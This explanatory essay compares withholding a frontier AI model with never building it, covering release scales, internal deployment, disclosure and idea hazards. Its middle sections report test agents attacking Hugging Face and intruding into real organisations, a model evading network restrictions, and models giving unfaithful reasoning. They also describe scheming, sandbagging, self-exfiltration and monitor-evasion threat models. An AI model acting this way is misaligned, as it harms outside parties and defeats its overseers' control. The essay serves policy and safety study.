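# Withholding an AI model from release compared with never building it

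## What lies between never building a model and releasing it?

Researchers at an AI laboratory expect their next model to be unusually good at finding flaws in software. A hospital's IT staff could use it to find and fix weak points in their systems, but an intruder could use it to find the same weak points and break in. The laboratory has several options between never training the model and publishing it for anyone to download. It could train the model and keep it secret, announce it without letting anyone use it, give access to a few security teams, or sell access to the public.

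*Non-creation* is deciding not to train a model that one could train. *Withholding* is keeping a finished model, or its full version, from the public. After withholding, unlike non-creation, a working model exists, some people know how to make another, and the developer can quickly reverse its decision. The two are easy to confuse because the public can't use the model in either case.

Developers now face this choice. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released, and it paused some work and slowed the model down (Constantin, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, 2026). By November, people at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep future models for internal use and whether to train new ones at all (Mills, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026).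 An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Mills relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources, so her article is better evidence that the debate is happening than of how many employees take each side.

### Training, weights and access

An AI model of this kind is mostly a very large set of numbers, called *weights*, which a program combines with what the user types to produce a reply. To train the model, the developer runs the program on enormous amounts of text and other material and gradually adjusts the weights towards better answers. In later rounds, the developer rewards the model for passing tests. The finished weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. They can also *fine-tune* it, which means giving it a further, much cheaper round of training to change how it behaves, including which requests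 it refuses.

The computing power needed to use a released model can be expensive. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates the hardware needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had published. At reduced numerical precision, it needed at least eight of Nvidia's H100 chips at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers. At its original precision, the chips cost about $300,000. Full fine-tuning needed 3.25 terabytes of memory, about eight times what the reduced version took up. Smaller models, rented chips and lighter methods of fine-tuning all lower the cost, and the prices date from early 2025. Still, the paper's distinction between an *available* model and an *accessible* one matters for any judgement about risk, because sums like these would deter a casual individual but be a minor expense for a government.

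Most people use a model through a service and never handle its weights. The weights stay on the developer's computers, and users send requests and receive replies over the internet, either through a chat page or through an API (an interface that lets other programs send requests). The developer can check who its users are, monitor their requests, limit how many they make, and block them. It can't do this to someone running a downloaded copy on their own computer. A model has *open weights* when its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Under *restricted access*, the developer lets only chosen users run the model, on its own terms and without giving them the weights.

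*Internal deployment* is a developer's use of a model in its own work, whether or not it releases the model. Some writers use the term only for systems that nobody outside the company can use, but Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, drop that condition because a model on public sale may also be writing code or producing training data for its successor. The internal copy can also differ from the public one. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes "helpful-only" versions, which developers design to comply with any request, and internal systems with permission to run code and start training runs.

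Outsiders learn what a model can do largely from its *system card*, the developer's published report on the model's abilities, testing and identified risks. A developer can publish test results without releasing the model. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic gave detailed scores for Claude Mythos Preview while keeping it from general release.

Building a model, using it internally and releasing it are separate decisions, as Anthropic's conduct in late 2026 shows. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would delay the public release of its latest model by six weeks, and the company also limited its own employees' use of the model. It also planned to try waiting two weeks before using new frontier models (the most capable of their time) to train later ones, as Johnson reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*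 (2026). The company had already told Mills that it had delayed the first phase of training for a recent model to improve security. Of these four measures, the public would notice only the delayed release without being told.

### Seven options

With these terms the laboratory's choices fall into a rough order, by how much leaves the building.

| Option | Who knows it can be done | Who knows how | Who can obtain its outputs | Who can alter it | Can the developer undo the step? |
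|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Not built | Nobody for certain | Nobody for certain; staff may have a plan | Nobody | Nobody | Yes, by training the model later |
| 2. Built and kept secret | Staff in the know | The staff who trained it | Staff with access | Staff with access | Mostly: it can delete the weights, but staff remember the method |
| 3. Built, result announced | Everyone who believes the announcement | The staff who trained it | Staff; the public sees only what the developer shows | Staff with access | It can delete the model but cannot recall the news |
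| 4. Method published, weights kept | Everyone who believes the results | Expert readers, as far as the paper goes | Staff, and users of any copy that others build | Staff; other groups can alter their own copies | No: readers keep the method |
| 5. Restricted access | Staff, chosen users and usually the public | The staff who trained it | Staff and chosen users | Staff; chosen users if the service offers fine-tuning | It can end access but cannot recall outputs |
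| 6. Public service | Everyone | Staff; outsiders can infer a little | Anyone the service accepts, within its filters | Staff; customers if the service offers fine-tuning | It can end access but cannot recall outputs |
| 7. Open weights | Everyone | Anyone can study the weights; the training recipe may stay private | Anyone with the hardware | Anyone with the hardware and skill | No: copies remain |

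In one example of the third option, according to Mills, a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old, with the help of a version of Claude that the company had not released. Such a demonstration is an *existence proof*, which shows publicly that a capability can be achieved but doesn't provide the means to achieve it. An older case comes close to the fourth option. According to *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019), the researchers behind Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expression in live video, disclosed the technique but kept their code private, and three years later nobody had turned it into an easy-to-use product. Google chose restricted access for Gemini 4 Argon in September 2026, withholding it from the public "for now", in the words of Digital Journal's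 *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

Most columns in the table widen steadily from top to bottom, but the column on who knows how to make the model does not. An expert may learn more about making a model from a good paper on one she cannot use than from a year as a paying customer of another. Publishing the method and giving access to the model are separate controls, and a developer can increase either without the other. Someone worried about misuse by ordinary criminals will care mostly about access, while someone worried about *replication*, an outside group building a system of similar ability, also has to consider how much of the method is published.

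The top two rows look the same to outsiders. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that a release gives outsiders some sign of what a developer has, while internal deployment gives them none. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal deployment, describes internally deployed systems as the ones outside AI researchers understand least. So a laboratory that declined to build its flaw-finding model would have trouble proving it.

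Ovadya and Whittlestone call the difficulty of undoing a step the *access ratchet*. As a technology becomes easier to use and more people find it worth using, access widens, and in general nobody can narrow it again. Their example is synthetic photographs of faces. Researchers could make fairly good ones for well over a year before websites let anyone generate them without expertise. After that, the capability was available for any use, including fake accounts. Access is easier to reverse when the developer runs a service, because it can switch the service off. With open weights, a hosting site can take the file down, but it cannot remove the copies that people have already made.

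*Staged release* has no row of its own because it moves through several rows over time. A developer first releases weaker versions or admits small groups of users, then widens access. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe timing the steps by fixed dates, by a review every couple of months, or by outside events that make further delay pointless, such as another group replicating the work. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019. The developer does not always control the pace. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights afterwards, but they leaked twelve days later, as Solaiman recounts in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Moving slowly from a hosted service to open weights therefore depends on keeping the weights secure in the meantime.

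### Where scales of release come from

Lists like this one go back to the argument over GPT-2. Some researchers praised OpenAI for holding back the full model, others called the decision futile or a publicity stunt, and the debate tended to become one of "open" against "closed". Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, tried to move past this by separating what a developer releases, when, and to whom. They also pointed out that full openness was only partly the default people supposed it to be, since few laboratories always published working systems and many papers lacked the data and code another group would need to repeat the result easily.

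Solaiman then arranged the options on a gradient with six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access through a simple interface, access through an API, downloadable, and fully open. More open systems are easier for outsiders to audit and study, but their developers have less control over misuse. More closed systems concentrate power in the few companies able to build them. Her "fully closed" level covers the second and third rows of the table, which are systems that nobody outside has heard of and systems the developer has announced, such as Google's Imagen and DeepMind's Gopher. Unlike the seven options, her gradient also separates downloadable models whose training data stays private from fully open ones like BLOOM, which over a thousand researchers developed in the open.

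The gradient has limits as evidence. Solaiman built it from systems that developers had publicised between 2018 and 2022, so it cannot be used to estimate how many were kept secret. She files GPT-2 under staged release because it first came out that way, but by 2023 anyone could download it, which is a good reason to treat staging as movement along the scale rather than a point on it. One pattern in her data has also weakened. Models with fewer than six billion parameters (individual weights) tended towards the open end and more powerful ones towards the closed end, but by early 2025 people could download Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters.

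Neither scale has a place for a model that nobody builds. Solaiman's starts with a system that exists, perhaps fully trained and known only to a small group inside the company. Whittlestone and Ovadya suggest that a review at the start of a project, like those in medical research, could lead a group not to pursue a line of work. They concede that this is hard in AI because much of the research produces general abilities with many uses, and they treat it as a separate decision from release. The first row of the table therefore comes from outside the tradition that supplied the other rows, and it may not belong on the same scale.

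### Two meanings of "ethically distinct"

That question is partly a moral one, and "ethically distinct" can mean two things. One is that the choices have different consequences. A laboratory with the flaw-finding model on its servers could have it stolen, use it for its own research, or give it to the people who defend hospital networks, none of which is possible if the laboratory never trained the model. On this reading, the moral difference is exactly as large as the difference in likely results, and it might favour either choice, depending on how good the security is and how much the defenders would gain.

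Saying that withholding a model differs from never building it can also mean that the choices differ in kind, even where their consequences match. Suppose one laboratory drops its plan to build a model, while another trains the model, tells nobody, never uses it and erases it a month later, without any leak. The public ends up in the same position either way. If someone still blames the second laboratory, whether for making something dangerous or for keeping something useful from hospitals, they believe the choices differ in kind.

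The second laboratory in this comparison may just have been lucky. If a thief had a real chance of getting in during that month, the laboratory ran a risk that the other did not, and that risk counts as a consequence even if nothing comes of it. A fair test of the second meaning has to compare cases with the same risks as well as the same outcomes, and real cases almost never match on both.

The Anthropic spokesperson's remark that keeping a model internal does not make it safe is a claim about consequences, so evidence about thefts, leaks and accidents is directly relevant to it. The next sentence of the statement, "Our responsibility starts in training", is ambiguous. It could mean that the danger starts in training, or that whoever makes a model is responsible for it from then on, whatever happens next. Whittlestone and Ovadya expected some conflicts between openness and prudence to remain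 even when the risks were better understood, and thought those would need philosophical work, which could draw on bioethics. If withholding a model differs in kind from never building it, that difference would be a conflict of this sort, since no measurement of leaks could confirm it or rule it out.

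## What does building a model change if it is never released?

Few laboratories would train a model and erase it a month later without ever using it, though that case would allow a clean comparison with never building one. Training a frontier model costs a great deal, and its developer can start using it the day training ends. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that wants national security policy to cover unreleased models, claims that every top AI company has models known only to its staff, and that in early 2026 these were about two months ahead of the best public ones. Outsiders can't easily check the two-month figure, but some gap is unavoidable because staff need weeks to prepare a new model for public use.

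Nearly every released model is withheld for some weeks first. Any danger that comes from building a model, rather than from releasing it, is present during those weeks and lasts for as long as the developer keeps the model.

### Know-how and weights

By training a model, a team learns whether its plan works, which data and methods produced the result, and which attempts failed. Employees take that knowledge with them when they change jobs. Developers also accumulate it from models the public never hears of. In a statement to Axios for *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, Anthropic described training "many different exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release". A developer that stopped after such a run could still repeat it faster than the first time by skipping the failed attempts.

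The weights are easier to steal or leak than the know-how. A thief who copies the file gets the benefit of the whole training run without paying for it. In February 2023 Meta announced its LLaMA language models and offered the weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Because Meta had already sent the file to people outside the company, the leak is weaker evidence of the risk to a model whose weights never leave the developer's servers. But the developer of such a model still has to guard the file for as long as it exists.

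"Internal" use can also include people who are not company employees. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Those filters did not run on its contractors' conversations with the models from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The 133 million figure counts conversations, whether or not they involved attempted misuse. Still, a safeguard built for the public may not apply to people who use a company's models before the public does.

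### Anthropic's Model 2

In a risk report published on 14 August 2026 and covering the period to 15 July, Anthropic disclosed a model, called Model 2, that it had not released and had no plans to release. Axios reported that staff were using it "heavily", along with Mythos 5, then Anthropic's top named model. They used both for coding, for generating training data and for agentic work (tasks of many steps that a model carries out with software tools). Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), so staff may work with a model for some time before outsiders learn that it exists.

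How much better Model 2 was depends on the measure. The LessWrong forum post *making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling it "overall slightly more capable" than Mythos 5. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) highlighted two figures. On a general index of capability, Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead, or roughly a month of progress. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the earlier Mythos Preview. A model like this could be very useful to its developer even if the public would barely notice the difference.

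Anthropic described Model 2 simply as one of its exploratory versions. thezvi suggests danger as one possible reason for withholding it, along with specialisation for internal tasks and a wish not to speed up rivals, so the model's existence does not prove that Anthropic thought it too dangerous to sell. Developers can also make heavy internal use of models that are available to the public, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6. According to the company's *Sabotage Risk Report*, staff used Opus 4.6 heavily for coding and data generation when it was the company's most capable model. When a developer withholds a model, only the developer gains from this kind of use.

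Data generation has the longest-lasting effects. A model can write practice problems, worked answers or sample conversations, and the developer can train the next model on them. Even if Anthropic deleted Model 2, code it had written could keep running, and models trained on its output would keep what they had learned from it. This is a concern if the model is *misaligned*, which Anthropic defines roughly as behaving in ways that a reasonable person who fully understood them would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. Two of the eight routes to catastrophe in Anthropic's report involve later models: a misaligned model could poison their training data or leave hidden weaknesses in code for them to exploit. Other routes include deliberately doing poor work on safety research and copying its own weights to outside computers.

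### What the change from "very low" to "low" means

In August Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low". In February, when it published Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the rating was "very low". The words are easier to interpret with the calculation behind them. For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic considers:

risk = chance that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that nobody prevents

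Anthropic adds up the risk from three kinds of misalignment. The first is misalignment it already knows about, which it considers likely to occur but not very harmful. The second is unknown misalignment that would show up across a wide range of situations, which it considers very unlikely because it would expect to have noticed it. The third is unknown misalignment that appears only in particular situations. Anthropic rates this risk as low too, but with less confidence, since rare behaviour is easier to miss.

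Much of this depends on the assumption that the models are unlikely to be good at evading Anthropic's oversight without leaving evidence. If they were good at it, the lack of evidence would prove little. As thezvi points out, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would then fail.

The change in rating covers Mythos 5 and Model 2 together, so it does not measure what Model 2 added. Axios also reported that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason for the change. Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests could no longer detect improvements. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had already questioned a different "very low" rating from February, for the risk that models would automate research. It found that Anthropic had based that rating mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's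 *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* indicates that the reviewers would probably have disputed the rating if they had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. They could also use their own tests of Opus 4.6 and evidence from its public use, but there is no evidence from public use for Model 2.

The first factor in the formula would be zero for Model 2 if Anthropic had never trained it. Withholding the model from the public leaves that factor unchanged and removes only the harm that would have come through outside use. That may be the smaller part of the misalignment risk. Anthropic argued that customers create less risk of a misalignment catastrophe than its own staff do, because they use its models less intensively and more conservatively. Withholding a model does remove most of the danger of misuse, because it keeps the model away from people who want to do harm.

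### The incidents of July 2026

Models under test have already harmed outsiders. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR investigated independently and reported on 26 August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Mills attributes the incident to unreleased models. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for deployment, and had held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

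The news led Anthropic to review its own tests. According to thezvi, it found 141,006 runs in which a model had unintended internet access, and three intrusions into real organisations. Anthropic disclosed the intrusions on 30 July. Anadolu Agency reported that the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and that the faulty tests dated back to April. Code from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems.

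Three intrusions in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. That rate would hardly matter to someone running a few hundred tests, but developers run so many that rare failures turn up. Anthropic went months without noticing the intrusions, and thezvi cited this delay as evidence against the company's claim that its monitoring would reveal a badly misaligned model.

Decisions about release did not protect the victims, because the agents reached them from inside the developers' own tests. The attacks could not have happened if the companies had never trained the models, but better isolation of the tests might also have prevented them. Both companies then worked on containment and monitoring. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company paused higher-risk training environments for unreleased models for several weeks and built a classifier, a program that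 flags suspect behaviour, to monitor them. It tried to design the classifier so that training would not reward a model for evading it. It also extended monitoring to most of its internal use of agents and kept some environments closed until staff could review them by hand.

Isolation failed again in September. An internal research model at OpenAI got past its network restrictions, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). OpenAI now requires its frontier training environments to be cut off from the internet. The incident came only two months after the Hugging Face attack, so it would be rash to assume that developers can reliably contain the models they decide not to release.

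### Two scenarios from before the incidents

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, published a year earlier by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, described larger dangers of internal use. Apollo expected companies to use their best models first to automate AI research, because AI researchers are their scarcest and most valuable staff. A company that did this well would improve its models faster and pull further ahead. It would then have less reason to sell its best model, since customers' use could reveal to rivals what the model could do. Apollo predicted that some systems might never be used outside the company. Model 2 fits that prediction, though Anthropic has not given competition as its reason for withholding it.

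In the first scenario, the company loses control after unknowingly assigning AI research to a *scheming* system, one that secretly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. The system may replace human safety researchers, and the work gives it access to computing power and to the development of its successors. If it also does the research meant to detect scheming, the people in charge may never discover that it is scheming.

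In the second scenario, automated research speeds up until a company has far more capable systems than anyone outside realises, and the people who control those systems gain power that governments and the public cannot see. Democratic institutions could then weaken gradually or break down abruptly. This could happen without a disobedient model, and a perfectly obedient one would make it easier. Withholding the model is worse than releasing it in this scenario, because release at least lets other people use the model and learn what it can do. If the company never builds the model, that model cannot contribute to either scenario, although a rival could still bring them about.

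The evidence from 2026 supports parts of the first scenario. Agents worked together outside the limits of their test, and OpenAI took days to find out. But METR judged that the agents attacking Hugging Face were mainly trying to understand how the test would score them, which falls far short of a plan to take over a research programme. The second scenario requires heavy internal use, which is now well documented, but this doesn't show that anyone has gained power over a government.

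### What developers could disclose

Both scenarios depend on outsiders not knowing what is going on. The Apollo group recommended limits on who inside a company may use its strongest systems, an internal board to oversee that use, and system cards shared with selected officials before internal use begins. Charnock and colleagues found in 2026 that little guidance yet existed on exactly what to report. Laws such as California's SB 53 require some reporting on internal use but do not specify the details.

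The proposed questions for developers fall into four groups. On capabilities, a developer would explain how its internal models relate to its public ones, how they score on a few tests relevant to automating AI research, and what share of the company's internal computing they use. On usage, it would list the kinds of task the models do, how long they run without human direction (seconds, hours or days), and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The safeguards questions include whether anyone has tried to make a model fool its monitors. The governance questions include which uses the company forbids and roughly how many employees have access.

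Publishing some of the answers could do harm. If a company revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, its rivals might rush to do the same. Details of monitoring could help an attacker or a misaligned model avoid it. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose publishing summaries and giving the sensitive parts to regulators or trusted outside reviewers. As an example of what a reviewer can find, they cite David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities.

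Anthropic already answered a few of these questions in its August report, including what Model 2 was for and how it compared with Mythos 5. Such disclosure would help most with the second scenario, since power is harder to accumulate in secret when regulators know what a company has. It would do less about theft, because weights are no harder to steal when a regulator knows they exist.

### What researchers learn by building

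Safety can also be a reason to build powerful models, because researchers can't study a failure that no existing system shows. Safety teams have relied on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes leave that reasoning out, or give a plausible explanation that doesn't match how they reached the answer. If the companies had stopped at weaker models, they might have kept trusting this method until somebody else's model exposed the problem. Tests on a finished model can also change a decision about release, as when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported in September 2026.

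Researchers also produce failures on purpose, which they can only do by training models. Anthropic has trained experimental models to be misaligned across many situations, to see what that looks like and whether its tests catch it. The bad behaviour was not subtle, and the company took this as a reason to think it would notice such behaviour in a model it meant to use. *making sense of the misalignment risk model* calls this a weak argument on its own, and Anthropic became less confident in it after the Hugging Face attack.

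Building a more capable model is harder to justify. If an existing model shows the failure, or if researchers can train it to, they don't need a stronger one to study it. Anthropic assumes that a good deal carries over from one generation to the next, since it judges Mythos 5 and Model 2 partly by the behaviour of weaker models that it trained in similar ways. The less sound this inference is, the more the company can learn about safety by building the next model, and the more likely that model is to surprise the people testing it.

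The effect of building an unreleased model depends largely on what other developers do. Anthropic's report covers both the total risk from its models and the risk they add if other companies have similar ones. If a rival is about to build the same model, a laboratory that doesn't build it prevents little of the danger and loses the chance to study it early. If the laboratory is well ahead of its rivals, building the model may create the danger it wants to study.

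The safety argument also doesn't justify everything companies do with unreleased models. Researchers can study a model with a copy, a sealed environment and time, without having it write most of the company's code or the next model's training data. thezvi is sceptical of much of Anthropic's reasoning but thinks a properly monitored pilot inside the company yields useful evidence, because a model may behave differently in real work than in a test. Such a pilot, however, is much smaller than the "heavy" use that Anthropic reported for Model 2, and it can end when the researchers have their answer.

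### Keep the models inside, or stop training?

The dispute inside OpenAI and Anthropic, which Mills reported in Axios on 24 November 2026, was partly about whether anyone can control such models. Her sources said researchers had found no technical solution for the most advanced ones. Some insiders believed the problem could be solved, but those who wanted training to stop were not convinced. If the companies kept their strongest models internal, they could still let outsiders benefit through products for particular kinds of work, such as science or mathematics. Neither company had formally decided any of this, as unwire.hk noted.

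Keeping the models internal would make it much harder for the public to misuse them. It would not stop an agent from escaping a test, a thief from copying the weights, or a model from deceiving its supervisors. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". The proposal would also leave a few companies in sole control of the most capable systems, which is how the second Apollo scenario begins.

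Anthropic accepted much of this criticism when its spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The spokesperson also said that the company is responsible for its own use of models, and that it may slow down or hold back even if that hurts the company. An employee who wants training to stop could agree with all of this and still doubt that the company will slow down or hold back. Employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

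## How does announcing a result help others build the same thing?

A company that keeps its best model internal often still has reasons to announce a strong result, such as attracting investors and recruits or warning people who may need to prepare. The news also helps other laboratories, and the company can't take it back once they have heard it.

A rival can learn from an announcement that something works, roughly how it works, how well, and at what cost. A developer can disclose any of these without the others, as Anthropic did with the existence proof from its unreleased version of Claude. Once a rival knows that something works, it can stop debating whether to try. A rough description of the method spares it many failed experiments, and test scores give it a target. It can use the cost to judge whether it can afford the attempt, so publishing a low figure may attract competitors who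 had assumed the project was too expensive.

### Idea hazards

Announcing a result can create what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an *idea hazard*. His paper *Information Hazards* (2011) catalogues the ways in which true information can cause harm or help someone cause it. A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon, while an idea hazard can come from a general idea alone. The idea of making a bomb from nuclear fission may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and demonstrating that such a bomb is possible makes it more likely that somebody will succeed in copying it.

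A model's weights are data in this sense, so a developer that withholds them addresses the data hazard. The idea hazard remains if the developer announces what the model can do.

Bostrom also describes an *attention hazard*, which can arise even when the idea is already public. Someone looking for a way to do harm has many options to search through, and publicity about one of them shortens the search. Clumsy secrecy can have the same effect, because an adversary who notices that an idea is being hidden may conclude that it is valuable. A statement that a model is too dangerous to release therefore carries some of the risk it is meant to avoid. Bostrom doesn't estimate how common or serious these harms are, or weigh them against the benefits of openness.

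### A rival's calculation

How much an announcement matters depends on what its audience already believed. Suppose that a rival laboratory could try to build a similar model at a cost of 100, and that success would be worth 300. The numbers are invented and the units don't matter. If *p* is the rival's estimate of its chance of success, the project is worth, on average:

expected value = *p* × 300 − 100

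Suppose a model costs 100 to build and returns 300 if it works. A company that puts the chance of success at 25% expects to lose 25, so it doesn't build the model. Then a rival announces that its own attempt worked. If the news raises the company's estimate to 90%, it now expects to gain 170 and goes ahead. A third company that already put the chance at 80% expected to gain 140 and would have built the model anyway, so the announcement changes the decisions only of companies that doubted the model would work.

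If a project costs 100 and returns 300 when it succeeds, it breaks even at a one-in-three chance of success. For a laboratory that puts the chance at 25%, even a vague or poorly supported claim that someone else has succeeded would be enough to justify the project if it raised that estimate to 40%, because the expected gain would then be 20. A description of the method can also change the decision without changing the laboratory's confidence. If it cut the cost from 100 to 60, the laboratory would expect to gain 15 even at 25%.

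The announcement can also discourage rivals, because the first company to succeed may take most of the customers. If building the model cost 100 and the value of coming second fell from 300 to 100, a rival that was 90% sure of succeeding would expect to lose 10. Rivals are more likely to be discouraged when the company sells the model than when it withholds it, because withholding leaves the market open to whoever copies the model.

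The rule about doubters also assumes that the rival has only one project to consider, but real laboratories choose between several. Suppose the laboratory that was 80% confident had another project worth 150 and could afford only one of them. Before the announcement, it would choose the other project, since 150 is more than 140. If the news raised its confidence to 90%, it would switch. People who already believed in the idea may also have been unable to get the money or computing power for it, and a competitor's success gives them a good argument to take to their managers.

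### Who can use the finding

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a framework for judging whether publishing research helps the people who would misuse it more than the people trying to stop them. It focuses on attackers, but the first half of the framework applies equally to a commercial rival that means no harm.

How much a publication helps an attacker depends first on *counterfactual possession*, meaning whether he would get the knowledge without it. He might discover it himself or learn it from other attackers. Researchers often add that some other group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this argument from the decision and tell researchers to ask what choice they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise, several laboratories close to the same result could each use the argument to justify publishing, and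 together cause the outcome they called inevitable.

Another factor is whether an attacker can use the research. He has to find and understand it, and he may need a lot of money, equipment and skill that no paper can supply. Some research meant for defence can also help attackers. For example, the design of a system for detecting fake text can help someone write fake text that avoids detection.

The same two questions apply to defenders. They may already know what the publication would tell them, especially if the technology has one obvious misuse. If the news does help, how much it helps depends on how many more people start working on a defence, whether a good defence exists, and how hard that defence is to spread.

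When a result is published, the balance between helping defenders and helping attackers varies greatly between fields. A software maker can often fix a flaw in weeks and send the repair to every user over the internet, so publishing a flaw after warning the maker usually helps defenders. In 2003, however, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from a key to any one of its doors, and the only complete remedy was to replace each building's whole lock system. The balance is worse still for nuclear weapons, since the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium doesn't help anyone defend against a nuclear attack.

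Shevlane and Dafoe expect AI misuse to be harder to defend against than software flaws, because many misuses exploit ordinary social habits. In one early case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice over the phone. People recognise one another by voice, and that habit can't be patched like software. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. This conclusion covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the economic and scientific benefits of publication, which could outweigh the harm.

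The people who gain most from a publication are capable enough to apply the finding but could not have made it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the *Goldilocks zone*. It includes even highly skilled people when only a handful of scientists in the world could make the discovery. It includes beginners when the publication is something like a ready-made program for breaking into computers, which they can run.

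Different parts of a publication help different groups. Code helps people who couldn't have written it from the paper, and weights help people who can't afford the training. A scientific insight is most useful to strong groups that came close to finding it themselves. An announcement without technical details probably helps even fewer groups, since it is useless to anyone who would need instructions. It helps the few organisations that could already have built the same thing but had not decided to. For a frontier model, these are other large laboratories and perhaps some governments.

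### What happened after developers held back six systems

The cases below all date from before 2025 or just after, and others have since matched or passed every withheld system. The cases are useful because their dates and motives are fairly well known.

| System and announcement | What the developer published | What it kept | Outside equivalent | Did the announcement cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
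| GPT-3, OpenAI, May 2020 | Results, design and training settings; paid access followed | Weights, training code, data | Gopher, trained by December 2020; OPT-175B, May 2022 | It hastened Gopher, which had begun; OPT-175B was a deliberate copy |
| AlphaFold 2, DeepMind, late 2020 | Contest results and an outline of the method | Full method, code and weights, until July 2021 | RoseTTAFold, July 2021, slightly less accurate | Largely, though the group already worked on the problem |
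| Imagen, Google, May 2022 | Paper and sample images | Weights, code, public demonstration | Stable Diffusion, August 2022; DeepFloyd IF, April 2023 | Not Stable Diffusion; DeepFloyd IF followed Imagen's design |
| Voicebox, Meta, June 2023 | Paper and sample recordings | Weights and code | F5-TTS, October 2024 | The paper supplied part of the method; demand already existed |
| AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Paper and a restricted website | Code and weights, until a limited release in November 2024 | Boltz-1, late 2024 | Yes, and so did the restrictions |
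| o1, OpenAI, September 2024 | Scores, sample reasoning, paid access | Method, weights, full reasoning | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Probably hastened it; related work had begun |

The best-studied case is OpenAI's language model GPT-3. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, traces how other groups came to have similar models. DeepMind finished training Gopher, which was better than GPT-3, seven months after OpenAI's paper. Meta took 23 months to produce OPT-175B, which was intended as a copy of GPT-3 but scored about 2% lower on average across 14 tests.

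DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power. According to Rethink Priorities, it and Google's other AI teams lacked the insight that such models were so useful and improved so predictably with size. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, knew what it wanted to copy but couldn't get enough chips, so it ended up with a much smaller model. The announcement was most useful to organisations that already had the resources to build such models, as the Goldilocks zone would predict.

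GPT-3 was only part of the reason DeepMind built Gopher, however. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher at DeepMind, told Cottier that colleagues there had started scaling up language models soon after he arrived in October 2019, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (2022) estimates that GPT-3 sped up this work at DeepMind and Google by about six months, with a 90% chance that the figure is between one month and 18. Cottier couldn't tell whether the push came from inside knowledge, the paper or the later publicity. DeepMind, as Irving describes it, resembles the laboratory in the example that already believed in the project but needed a reason to prioritize it.

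OpenAI tried to limit publicity by writing a deliberately dull paper about GPT-3. For about seven weeks, few people searched for the model online. Interest then jumped when early users with access through OpenAI's API posted examples on Twitter of GPT-3 writing working code. Rethink Priorities ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that most sped up the development of similar models, ahead of donated computing power and free software. Restricting access can therefore reduce an idea hazard as well as misuse, because without outside users there are few vivid demonstrations beyond the developer's own.

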